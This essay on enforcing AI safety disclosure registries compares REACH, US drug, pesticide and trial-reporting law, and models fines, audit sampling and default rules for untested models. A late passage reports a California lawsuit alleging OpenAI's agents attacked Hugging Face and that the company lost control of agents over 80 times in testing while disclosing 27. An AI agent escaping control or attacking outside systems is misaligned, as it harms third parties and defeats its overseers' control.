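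The national standard that followed it, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps these sample sizes and pass rates as reference methods. It applies the sample of 4,000 separately to text, images, audio and video. For the model's answers, it requires one sample checked by people and one checked with software. The 2024 document had separate samples for keyword searches and for classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories.

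A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to measure an overall pass rate. If 90% of answers are acceptable, the margin of error is about two percentage points, and a model with a true rate of 88% would score at least 90% only about 3% of the time. But a model can have a high overall rate and still fail completely on one type of risk. Providers draw the questions from a bank of at least 2,000 that covers 31 types of risk, with at least 50 questions on each of the 17 main types. With a bank of 2,000, a model could fail all 50 questions on each of three types and still give acceptable answers to 92.5% of the questions.

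The 2024 document also tells providers to pay attention to whether their models could help write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but gives no sample size or pass rate for those risks. An AI registry concerned with catastrophic harm would need a separate minimum for each dangerous capability.

The 2025 standard also sets sample sizes for checking a provider's own records. For example, assessors should read at least 10% of the provider's safety assessments of data sources. A provider with 20 such assessments would have to show only two, so this percentage can give too small a sample, as REACH's would in a small registry.

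### Finishing before the model is replaced

ECHA usually needs 17 to 23 months to reach a final decision, and registrants then often have years to supply the data. AI developers replace their models much faster. In the survey of coding scores described earlier, each company released a new one about every eight weeks on average. At that pace, a developer would release about nine more models during a 17-month check.

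A late finding can still be useful because developers often keep selling older models, people may use downloaded weights for years, and a registrant may reuse a faulty test method in its next filing. But it would come too late to protect most of the people who used the model when it was new.

An AI registry should be able to work faster than ECHA because it doesn't have to wait for animal studies. It could finish an audit in seven weeks by picking the claims on the day of filing, giving the developer one week to hand over records it should already have, spending four weeks on tracing and re-testing, and allowing two weeks for objections. Slower studies, such as trials of how much a model helps beginners, would have to start before release, or the registry could mark the claim as unverified until they finish.

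An AI registry could also combine quick and thorough checks. Avenhaus analyses a case in which a violator gains more the longer a violation goes unnoticed. Inspectors make a thorough inspection at the end of the year and lighter ones in between, which detect violations sooner but sometimes raise false alarms. A registry could compare hashes and re-test a few claims after every release, and do a full audit once a year on an unannounced date. The Chinese standard already expects providers to repeat their own safety assessment after every important update.

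A registry can take longer to estimate the overall share of false claims than to audit individual models, but it should not take as long as the IRS, which published its tax estimates for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. Old IRS figures remain useful because the share of tax that people pay on time has stayed between 82% and 85% since 2001. Nobody has shown that the accuracy of AI filings is nearly as stable, so a registry should publish its estimate every year, even if the margin of error is wide.

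## Penalties for missing, late and false evidence

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). People considering an offence compare what they would gain with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. A fine F therefore deters a false or missing claim if

p × F > G

where p is the chance of having to pay the fine and G is the gain. If detection always leads to a $1 million fine, a 5% chance of detection deters gains of up to $50,000, and a 20% chance deters gains of up to $200,000. In the sampling plan described earlier, auditors would detect 50% of false high-consequence claims, which would deter gains of up to $500,000, but only 2.5% of false low-consequence ones, which would deter gains of up to $25,000.

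In practice, someone also has to take the case to court and win. If only one detected false claim in five led to a fine, the chance of a fine would fall from 50% to 10%, and the fine would deter only false claims that gain the registrant less than $100,000.

In theory, a regulator could save money by auditing rarely and fining heavily, since a 1% chance of a $100 million fine costs a developer as much on average as a 50% chance of a $2 million fine. But the law usually caps fines, and a small developer may be unable to pay a huge one. Auditing rarely would also leave more errors in the registry uncorrected.

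### What the laws allow

The New York figures below come from the text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Legislature. The Illinois and California figures come from a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The EU figures come from Article 101 of the AI Act.

| Law | What a developer can be fined for | Maximum | Who acts |
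|---|---|---|---|
| New York, disclosure statement | Not filing it, or not correcting false information in it | $1,000 a day | The state office, after a hearing |
| New York, other duties | Missing documents, false or misleading statements about risk, unreported incidents, breaking its own framework | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general, in court |
| Illinois | Violations of the act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general, in court |
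| California | Violations of the act | $1 million | Attorney general, in court |
| EU, general-purpose models | Breaking the rules, ignoring requests, refusing access, giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

New York forbids every frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general can seek penalties under the act only from large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue, for example, would break the law by inventing a test score but would face no fine under the act.

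The act also doesn't specify how to count violations. The maximum penalty for a report with ten false statements would be $1 million if a court treated the report as one violation, but $28 million (1 + 9 × 3) if it counted each statement separately.

A developer can be fined another $1,000 for each further day it goes without filing a disclosure statement, so it always has a reason to file. Missing the deadline for a transparency report instead carries a single capped fine, and a longer delay doesn't raise the cap. A court may still set a higher fine within the cap for a long delay, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

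The EU's cap on fines rises with a company's turnover. A provider with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. Even a 5% chance of paying that would deter a provider from breaking the rules for gains of up to €60 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the cap is €15 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. It must also consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

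### The EU cap for misleading information

Sources disagree about the maximum fine for providers that fail to comply with the AI Office's information requests or deny it access to a model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a cap of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The consolidated text from Osborne Clarke sets the cap at 3% or €15 million, and applies it to supplying misleading information as well. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which uses them for companies that mislead national authorities or outside assessors.

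Article 101 applies only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It mentions misleading information in the same clause as formal requests for information, so a provider might argue that the clause doesn't cover a false score it sent in a model report without being asked. The Commission could reply that the provider broke another rule of the act by sending the false score. It could also avoid the argument by formally asking the provider to confirm the main claims in its report, since a false answer would clearly fall under the clause.

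### Honest mistakes

New York's ban on false and misleading statements exempts honest mistakes, but only if the developer believed what it wrote and the statement was reasonable given what the developer knew and did. California's law contains the same exception.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example reports that its model answered 24% of the virology questions correctly, but the true figure is 41%. The exception would cover some explanations for the error and not others:

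- The grading software had a subtle fault that the developer's normal checks missed. The statement was probably both honest and reasonable.
- An engineer had warned that crashes were counting as wrong answers, but nobody passed the warning on to the authors of the report. They wrote in good faith, but the company's statement may not have been reasonable.
- The developer ran the test five times and chose the lowest score because it looked safer. Even if 24% was the true result of that run, the statement was misleading and the developer did not make it in good faith.

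Without such an exception, a developer could be fined for any honest error in a long system card. Testing methods are new, and competent laboratories disagree about results. But the exception makes it harder for the attorney general to win a case, because the outcome may depend on what the developer knew and how carefully it worked. A log of every run and a record of staff warnings would help both the attorney general and an honest developer.

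The exception covers only statements. A developer cannot rely on it after publishing no transparency report or leaving false information in its disclosure statement.

### How large the gain is

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, or $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Filing a disclosure statement a year late could cost the company $365,000, which is less than four minutes of revenue.

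However, a developer's gain from a false or missing claim is only the extra profit it makes or the cost it avoids as a result, not its whole revenue. OpenAI would earn most of its revenue even if every claim in its filings were true, and it has to spend much of that revenue on running its models.

For many claims, a registrant gains little by lying. Misstating the languages a model supports might bring in a few customers, who would soon notice, so a $1 million fine is more than enough to deter it. Leaving out a test saves the registrant the cost of running it. If a trial with human volunteers costs $400,000, a 50% chance of a $1 million fine would make skipping it unprofitable, but a 20% chance would not.

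A false claim about a serious risk can be worth far more. Suppose reporting its true virology score would have forced the developer to spend three weeks improving its safeguards before release. If the new model adds $20 million a week in profit, and the delay would have postponed half of that and lost the rest, the false score is worth $30 million. A $1 million fine would not outweigh that gain even if the developer were certain to pay it. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $60 million. The EU's cap allows a fine that large for a company of this size, but New York's cap for a first violation does not.

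Developers can also lose customers, face private lawsuits and, under some laws, lose access to the market. These risks may deter a well-known company more than the fine does. They are less of a threat to a developer that expects to run out of money unless it releases its model soon.

### ClinicalTrials.gov

A large fine can have little effect if nobody imposes it, as the American register of clinical trials shows. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many drug and device trials to report their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website run by the National Institutes of Health. The results are normally due within a year after researchers collect the last data on the trial's main outcome.

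*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41% of them on time and 64% by the date of the check. Companies complied more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors.

The law allows a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for each further day if the sponsor does not fix the problem within 30 days of a formal notice. Inflation adjustments have since raised these amounts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent its first formal notice only in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma over a kidney cancer trial, and the company then submitted its results. By the end of 2024 the agency had sent only a handful of notices and fined nobody.

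The FDA could easily detect most of these violations, because the website records when each trial's results are due and software can compare that date with today's. But the agency hardly ever acted, so the chance of paying a fine was close to zero. The daily fine also starts only after a sponsor receives a notice, so a sponsor that never got one could miss the deadline by years without owing anything.

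The 41% who reported on time must have had other reasons, such as conscience, habit or concern for their reputation. Most AI developers would probably file something without a threat too. But an AI registry could avoid the FDA's problem with missing documents by making the first fine automatic. Its software could send a notice the day after a deadline and start a daily fine a week later, unless an official stopped it. False claims would still need an investigation.

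### National penalties under REACH

ECHA cannot fine a company for a bad dossier. Article 126 of REACH leaves penalties to the member states and requires them to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The penalties vary widely. In France, knowingly supplying inaccurate information about a substance can lead to two years in prison and a fine of €75,000, or €375,000 for a company. In Britain, which kept its national rules when it left the EU system, a serious breach can lead to an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison.

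A regulator that can always insist on missing evidence needs smaller fines than one that cannot. Suppose a registrant has left out an animal study that costs €500,000, and a country can fine it up to €375,000, France's maximum for a company that knowingly supplies false information. Because ECHA can still order the study, the registrant may gain only from the delay. If it can earn 5% a year on the money, a five-year delay is worth about €108,000, and a 29% chance of the full fine would be enough to deter it. If ECHA could not order the study, the registrant would save the full €500,000, and even a certain fine would be too small to deter it.

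The follow-up figures show that national authorities usually obtained the data ECHA asked for. But a company's risk of punishment still depends on where it is based. The EU avoided this problem for general-purpose AI models by letting the Commission impose the fines. Christoph contrasts this with European data protection law, where 27 national systems have slowed enforcement and some authorities lack resources.

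### Reduced penalties for self-reporting

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that a regulator can offer a lower penalty to offenders who confess without weakening deterrence. If the fine for a false claim is $1 million and the chance of paying it is 20%, a developer that stays silent expects to pay $200,000. If the regulator charges $190,000 to those who confess, confessing is slightly cheaper. The expected penalty for making a false claim stays almost the same, and the regulator no longer has to search for the offenders who confess.

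The discount for confessing has to be very large when detection is unlikely. If the chance of paying the $1 million fine is 5%, staying silent costs $50,000 on average. Halving the fine for those who confess wouldn't attract anyone who cared only about money, because they would pay $500,000, ten times as much.

The offer must also end before the registry announces which claims it will audit. Once auditors choose a claim, the chance of exposure might jump to 50%. If the discount were still available then, every developer could wait to see whether its claim was chosen.

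Early corrections to an AI registry would let customers and officials act on the correct score. But developers often discover mistakes after release, when a correction is embarrassing and silence is easy. A registry could therefore waive the fine for an honest error that a developer corrects within, say, two weeks of finding it.

The US Environmental Protection Agency tried something similar in 1991. It offered chemical companies reduced penalties, capped at $1 million per company, if they handed over studies of serious risks that they should already have reported. Companies submitted more than 10,000 reports, which shows that such an offer can bring in a lot of missing evidence and how much companies had withheld.

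New York's act sets no fixed penalty reduction for self-reporting. The attorney general could seek a smaller penalty when a developer corrects its own error quickly, but the developer cannot know this in advance, so it has less reason to come forward.

### Why harsher penalties can make filings vaguer

A developer can reduce its risk of a fine by making more accurate claims or by making fewer claims that anyone could prove false. For example, "We assessed biological risks and consider them acceptable" is much harder to disprove than "The model answered 24% of 150 questions correctly."

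Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a court will treat an honest mistake in a detailed result as a violation. If the fine is $1 million, publishing the detail carries an expected cost of $20,000, which the developer may accept for the sake of its reputation. If the fine is $100 million, the expected cost is $2 million, and its lawyers will probably advise it to leave the number out if the law allows. New York's law could well allow this, because it requires only a summary of results.

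New York can also fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, so a cautious developer will promise less. Anthropic may have done this in its separate framework for California, which Gallagher considers much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, though it could have had other reasons for writing it.

A registry can limit this problem by specifying what a filing must contain. If every risk claim had to include a score, the model version, the number of questions and the test conditions, software could immediately flag a claim that offered only a reassuring sentence. The registry could then fine vague filings as incomplete and keep its heaviest penalties for deliberate falsehoods. Raising fines without such requirements would probably leave auditors with less to check.

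Protecting staff who report false claims would also help, because it raises the chance of detection without raising the fine. An employee may know something outsiders don't, such as that the developer ran a test five times. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, whistleblowers in California can sue a developer that violates their rights and recover their legal costs.

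### Enforcement so far

New York cannot enforce its act until 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. On 17 November 2026 the attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, which will pursue violations of the act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes reports that James has chosen Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's economic justice division, to lead the unit, and that hiring is under way.

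The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but it does not appear to have done so yet. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses its concerns with the provider, and to use formal powers if the dialogues fail. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

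A slow start need not mean that enforcement will stay weak. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph says they made platforms take the rules more seriously. The AI Office has fewer staff for its task than the Commission's platform team had, which may limit how many cases it can open.

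California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, but the state's largest case against an AI developer so far does not seem to rely on it. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and over other incidents. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a blogger's summary of the complaint, doesn't list SB 53 among the alleged violations either.

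One possible reason is that the older laws fit the case better. SB 53's ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk and its management, while the Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive and unfair business practices of any kind. Bonta can also ask a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Giving up the gain adds little deterrence when detection is rare. With a 5% chance of being caught, it lowers the fine needed to deter a violation only from 20 times the gain to 19 times.

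California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company told the public it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, when it knew these safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If this is true, anyone who relied on the disclosures would have seriously underestimated the problem, even if all 27 were accurate.

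OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson said that it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack, and that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta's office subpoenaed the company at the end of September and alleges that it received little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages in reply. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

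The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each of 100,000 customers whom OpenAI had misled, each entity could owe $250 million.

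*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight other state attorneys general brought against OpenAI under general laws in October. According to Vinyas, most of the state suits use the incidents mainly to argue that OpenAI deceived ChatGPT's users, and some seek court orders that would make the company disclose incidents or pause some of its work until outsiders verify its safeguards.

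Private groups cannot sue under New York's or Illinois's frontier AI acts, but some are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four organisations seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and cite the companies' own warnings about catastrophic risk as evidence. Developers' lawyers may conclude from such cases that even accurate, candid statements about risk are dangerous to publish.

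## Who bears the burden when the evidence is missing

A fine punishes a company after someone has proved a violation. Lawmakers can also decide in advance what happens to a product while its evidence is missing. People usually call this the burden of proof, but it combines three burdens that can fall on different parties:

- **Production:** who has to run the tests and hand over the results.
- **Persuasion:** who loses if the authority examines the evidence and remains unsure.
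- **Waiting:** who bears the cost while the question is open. If sales stop, the company loses income and its customers lose the product. If sales continue, the public runs a risk that nobody has measured.

The makers of brenolate, the invented hydraulic-fluid additive, bear the burden of production. They also bear the burden of persuasion once ECHA examines their read-across argument, because they must run the reproductive test if the agency finds the argument too weak. But they can keep selling brenolate until then, so the mechanics who top up the fluid by hand bear the risk in the meantime.

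### What REACH moved to industry

Before REACH, chemicals laws often left the authorities to produce the evidence themselves. Under the American Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, EPA generally could not order tests without evidence that a chemical might be risky or that people were widely exposed to it. In three decades it required testing of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews. REACH requires the company to supply the data even when the authorities have no such evidence.

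REACH moved less of the other two burdens. A registrant must justify every waiver and read-across argument, but an unsound argument succeeds if nobody examines it. ECHA had checked less than a quarter of registrations by the end of 2025. Führ and colleagues cite estimates that one full-time employee can complete about five checks a year and that a check takes 461 days on average. A registrant who fails a check can fix the breach by submitting the data the law required from the start.

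### Esso Raffinage

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 21 January 2021* (2021) addresses who must do what when a company answers a request for data with something else. ECHA began checking a dossier on a chemical substance from the French company Esso Raffinage in July 2010. In November 2012 it gave the company a year to supply several items, including a study of whether the substance harms unborn rabbits. On the last day, Esso instead sent documents arguing that other information could replace the study.

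ECHA took almost 17 months to respond. In April 2015 it wrote to the French environment ministry that it found the documents unconvincing and Esso in breach, and asked the ministry to enforce the decision. Esso sued to have the letter annulled. The General Court of the European Union (2018) agreed with Esso, and Germany appealed.

Germany argued that ECHA had asked for a specific study and only needed to note that it had not arrived. It said that if the agency had to assess every substitute for that study, companies could prolong the procedure while possibly dangerous substances stayed on sale. ECHA itself opposed the appeal, as did Esso and a coalition against animal experiments.

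The Court of Justice dismissed Germany's appeal. It held that registrants must avoid animal tests whenever possible, even after ECHA has ordered one, so the agency must examine any alternative they send. If the alternative is inadequate, ECHA must adopt a formal decision, with the usual rounds of comments from the registrant and the member states. Based on ECHA's timelines for ordinary compliance checks, those rounds would add roughly 5 to 11 months.

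The judgment also strengthened ECHA's position. A registrant still has to deliver the study by the deadline unless its alternative meets the legal rules, so it bears the risk that the alternative will be rejected. ECHA's finding of a breach binds the national authorities, which can choose only the type and size of the penalty. The Court of Justice of the European Union added that a company must meet the registration requirements to keep making or selling its substance. A company with missing data can therefore lose its legal right to sell, though in practice a national authority still has to stop the sales.

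Gaps can remain for years under this system. ECHA's *Decision taken under Article 42(1) of the REACH Regulation* concerns an organic peroxide. The agency requested a study of harm to unborn animals in October 2016 and found that it was still missing after an update in February 2020.

An AI registry could avoid part of the kind of delay seen in the Esso case by setting an early deadline for substitutes. A developer that wanted to replace a test with an argument would have to submit the argument within, say, two weeks of the request, rather than waiting until the day the results were due.

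### Revoking a registration

Revocation moves the burden of waiting to the company, which must stop making or importing the substance. ECHA does revoke registrations, but seldom because of poor evidence. After Brexit, it revoked about 2,900 British registrations that their holders had not transferred to a company in the EU, some 3% of all registrations, according to Speciality Chemicals Magazine's *2900 UK REACH registrations revoked*. Chemycal, a regulatory news service, reports that ECHA also suspends the registrations of companies under EU sanctions. By contrast, EcoMundo's *4 registration dossiers revoked by ECHA* describes a campaign in which the agency re-examined 43 dossiers for completeness and revoked one.

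ECHA has told member states that it cannot revoke the registration of a company that ignores a final evaluation decision, according to Chemycal's *Revocation of the REACH Registration Decisions*. Führ and colleagues argue that the agency can already withdraw some registration numbers, because European authorities have a general power to correct their own unlawful decisions. Their example is dossiers that registrants had filled with more or less arbitrary Google search results.

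The two positions are partly compatible. A dossier full of search results should never have received a registration number, so ECHA would be correcting its own mistake by revoking it. That argument fits less well when a company filed a complete dossier, received its number lawfully, and later refused to run a test. Führ and colleagues would prefer an explicit rule, which would settle both cases.

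### The abandoned revision of REACH

The European Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020 and planned to give ECHA explicit power to revoke registrations. By April 2025 it was considering a ten-year limit on each registration, after which the company would have to revalidate it. Companies can currently keep a registration indefinitely without renewing it.

*Directions for the REACH revision* (2025), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, supports both ideas but prefers a limit of about five years. It notes that companies update only 10% of registrations a year. Under a limit, a company that did nothing would eventually lose its registration. But ClientEarth says the Commission's version would require little work from registrants. That version would therefore have removed abandoned dossiers more reliably than poor ones.

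The European Environmental Bureau (2025), a federation of environmental groups, wanted registrations to be renewed only if the dossier complied with the law. This would have shifted much more of the burden to registrants, but someone would have had to check every dossier. ECHA's published totals imply about 68,500 registrations, so renewing each once a decade would mean examining about 6,850 a year. ECHA's checks covered nearly 1,200 in 2025. Joint submissions would reduce the work.

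In *Stepping up enforcement of REACH* (2021), the industry group Cefic supports revocation as a last resort against companies that file empty dossiers and refuse to improve them. Companies would first get a warning and a mandatory discussion period, during which they could keep selling, and an appeal would suspend the revocation. Cefic also wants to protect firms in a joint submission whose lead registrant fails to respond. These protections against error are reasonable, but together they would make the public bear the burden of waiting until the last appeal had failed.

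None of this became law. The Commission's internal quality-control board rejected a draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall announced there would be no proposal, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background note for ministers, attributes the decision to the long uncertainty that reopening the law would create for an industry under pressure from high energy costs and foreign competition.

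The Commission can still amend REACH's annexes through a simpler procedure, for instance to require more data on low-volume substances. According to the National Law Review, changes to the registration procedure are not under consideration for now, which would rule out a time limit.

### American pesticides and medicines

American pesticide law gives missing data a more direct consequence. EPA can order the makers of a registered pesticide to supply more studies (a "data call-in"). A maker has 90 days to show that it is taking steps to obtain them. If it doesn't, or if it later misses the deadline for the studies, EPA can announce that it will suspend the product. The suspension takes effect after 30 days unless the maker complies or requests a hearing. The hearing mainly concerns whether the maker did what EPA ordered, so the agency doesn't have to prove that the pesticide is dangerous.

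EPA has used this power rarely and slowly. In 2013 it ordered AMVAC, the only manufacturer of the weedkiller DCPA, to submit more than 20 studies, with a final deadline of January 2016. Several were still missing at the deadline, including one on the thyroid in developing young. EPA did not announce that it intended to suspend DCPA until April 2022. AMVAC submitted the thyroid study four months later, but EPA suspended the product in August 2023 because other data were still missing. It lifted the suspension that November, after AMVAC had sent enough of the missing data.

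The thyroid study proved very important, because in August 2024 EPA took DCPA off the market over the risk to unborn babies, using its emergency powers for the first time in almost 40 years. EPA had had a strong default available since 2016, but an official still had to decide to use it.

For new medicines, the burden of waiting falls on the company and on patients who might benefit. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, even if the agency misses its deadline. Previously, under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected.

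The sedative thalidomide showed the danger of that rule. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept it off the American market from 1960 by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Elsewhere, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress required drugs to be explicitly approved before they could be sold.

American drug law still treats silence as permission at an earlier stage. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after notifying the FDA unless the agency objects. Few people are exposed at that point, and doctors watch them closely. Lawmakers can therefore choose a different default for each stage of a product's release.

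### One missing test under five designs

Suppose the developer in the virology example builds a stronger model. Its test scores suggest it might help beginners grow a virus. A trial with volunteers would show whether it does, but take ten weeks and cost $400,000. The developer skips the trial and states in its filing that the biological risk is low.

If an AI registry copied REACH, it would list the model first, perhaps select the filing for review later, and then order the trial. The model would be on sale throughout. Several other designs would put more of the burden on the developer.

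**An unsupported claim counts as false.** The registry would treat the model as one that can help beginners, and the developer would need the safeguards the law requires for such a model. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The design works only if the law lists the claims every filing must contain. Otherwise the developer could omit the claim about biological risk, and the registry would have no claim to treat as false.

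An untested model goes into the highest risk class, whatever its developer claims. The registry's software would detect the missing trial and apply the strictest duties, such as tighter security for the model's weights and closer monitoring of users. If these duties cost $2 million a month more than those of the next class down, a trial with a good result would pay for itself in about six days.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained in 1981 why assuming the worst when evidence is missing draws out information. Suppose four developers have models with risk levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each roughly knows its own. If the registry treats an untested model as average, at 2.5, the two safest developers will test and the other two won't. If it treats an untested model as a 4, the developer at level 3 also gains by testing.

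The developer at level 4 gains nothing from a test and may accept the highest class without one. The registry would then never learn how dangerous that model is, so the duties of that class would have to either be enough for a very dangerous model or include the test itself.

Hadfield and colleagues propose making it illegal to deploy an unregistered model or use its services. Companies, individuals and government bodies that buy AI services could help enforce this by asking the developer for evidence of registration. A developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures could lose its registration.

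The missing trial would not trigger this ban by itself, because under the proposal developers need to report only known capabilities, and this developer doesn't know the result. If registration depended on the trial, however, a hospital that had built its records system on the model would have to switch to another when the registration ended. Officials might hesitate to cause that much disruption, so a registry would need a transition period for existing customers. The ban would also be hard to enforce against individuals who run downloaded copies.

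**The developer must present a safety case**, a structured argument backed by evidence. For the virology risk, the developer might argue that the model cannot help a beginner, that its safeguards would block such help, or that other obstacles would still prevent an attack. The first argument fails without the trial. The developer could rely on the second, but would then need to show that the safeguards withstand determined attackers.

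A safety case puts the burden of persuasion on the developer and leaves it free to choose the evidence. Who bears the burden of waiting depends on whether the developer may release the model before anyone accepts the case. Signatories of the EU code make a similar argument in their model reports, but they don't need the AI Office's approval to start selling. Britain chose a stricter rule for offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator cannot run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

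A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. So a reviewer of the virology case would need to look for evidence against it as well as follow its argument.

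Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If that regulator required the trial, the model would stay off the market until the results arrived, even if officials did nothing. But requiring approval for release would not address the risks of a model the developer already uses internally, unless the law also covered that use.

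| Design | The model while the trial is missing | What changes its position |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of REACH | On sale as normal | The registry selects the filing and orders the trial |
| Unsupported claim counts as false | On sale with safeguards against biological misuse | The developer files a good result |
| Highest risk class | On sale with the strictest duties | The developer files a good result |
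| Ban on unregistered models | Off the market, if registration requires the trial | The registry accepts the filing |
| Safety case | On sale or not, depending on whether release needs acceptance | A reviewer accepts or rejects the argument |
| Approval before release | Off the market | The regulator approves the model |

### Choosing a default

Making developers wait has a cost too. Suppose the model is worth $20 million a week to its developer and users together, so waiting out the ten-week trial costs $200 million. Suppose also that a biological disaster would cost $100 billion and extra safeguards would cost $5 million over the ten weeks. The table gives the expected cost of each choice for two guesses about the chance that the model contributes to a disaster in that time.

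| Chance of disaster | Release as normal | Release with safeguards that remove 90% of the risk | Release with safeguards that remove 50% | Wait for the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $15 million | $55 million | $200 million |
| 1 in 200 | $500 million | $55 million | $255 million | $200 million |

These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster precisely. But in this example, normal release never has the lowest expected loss, and waiting has the lowest only when the risk is high and the safeguards are weak. A registry could therefore put most untested models in the highest class and ban release only when it doubts the safeguards. It could just mark low-consequence claims, such as which languages a model supports, as unverified.

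### Objections

A law can place the burden of evidence on developers without requiring them to prove that a model poses no risk. Drug companies have to submit adequate studies, but the FDA accepts that an approved drug may still have unknown side effects. An AI registry could likewise specify the trial, the number of volunteers and the result that would count as acceptable. Without such a standard, critics of these designs are right to object that nobody can prove the absence of a risk. No amount of testing could show that a model would never help anyone grow a virus, so requiring developers to show this would amount to a ban.

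The cost of evidence falls hardest on small firms. A $400,000 trial is less than 0.1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, the level above which New York's full duties apply, but it could ruin a company with ten employees. Revenue thresholds protect small firms, though a small firm could still build a dangerous model. Companies whose products use the same underlying model could share the cost of a trial, as chemical makers do in joint submissions. A firm that had modified the model would need to show that the shared result still applied.

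Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor users who run their own copies, and those users can remove safeguards. A highest-risk class that required monitoring would therefore in effect ban the release of untested weights, which would hurt researchers and companies that depend on open models. However, developers can't recall the weights if the trial later goes badly, so the case for testing before release is stronger than for a model on the developer's own servers.

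Regulators could also become a bottleneck. If approval took 461 days, the average for ECHA's checks, most models would be out of date before they went on sale. Staffing may be less of a problem than the delay. Checking four models from each of ten developers would take eight reviewers at ECHA's rate of five checks per reviewer a year, though a frontier model may take more work than a chemical. A regulator could also allow release to a limited group of vetted users if it had not objected within 30 days, much as the FDA does for first trials in people. Automatic defaults avoid most of the queue, because the highest class would apply without a review.

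In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that regulation should start with mandated transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A list of required tests written in 2023 would have missed some of the risks that developers test for today. Published reports also let outsiders find weaknesses before lawmakers decide what to require.

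But disclosure laws can't supply results from a test that nobody has run. Readers of a transparency report may not even notice that a test is missing, because the American laws do not say which tests a report must cover. A modest improvement would be to list a few serious risks and require developers to write "not tested" beside any they haven't tested for. This would still be a transparency rule, and it would cost developers almost nothing.

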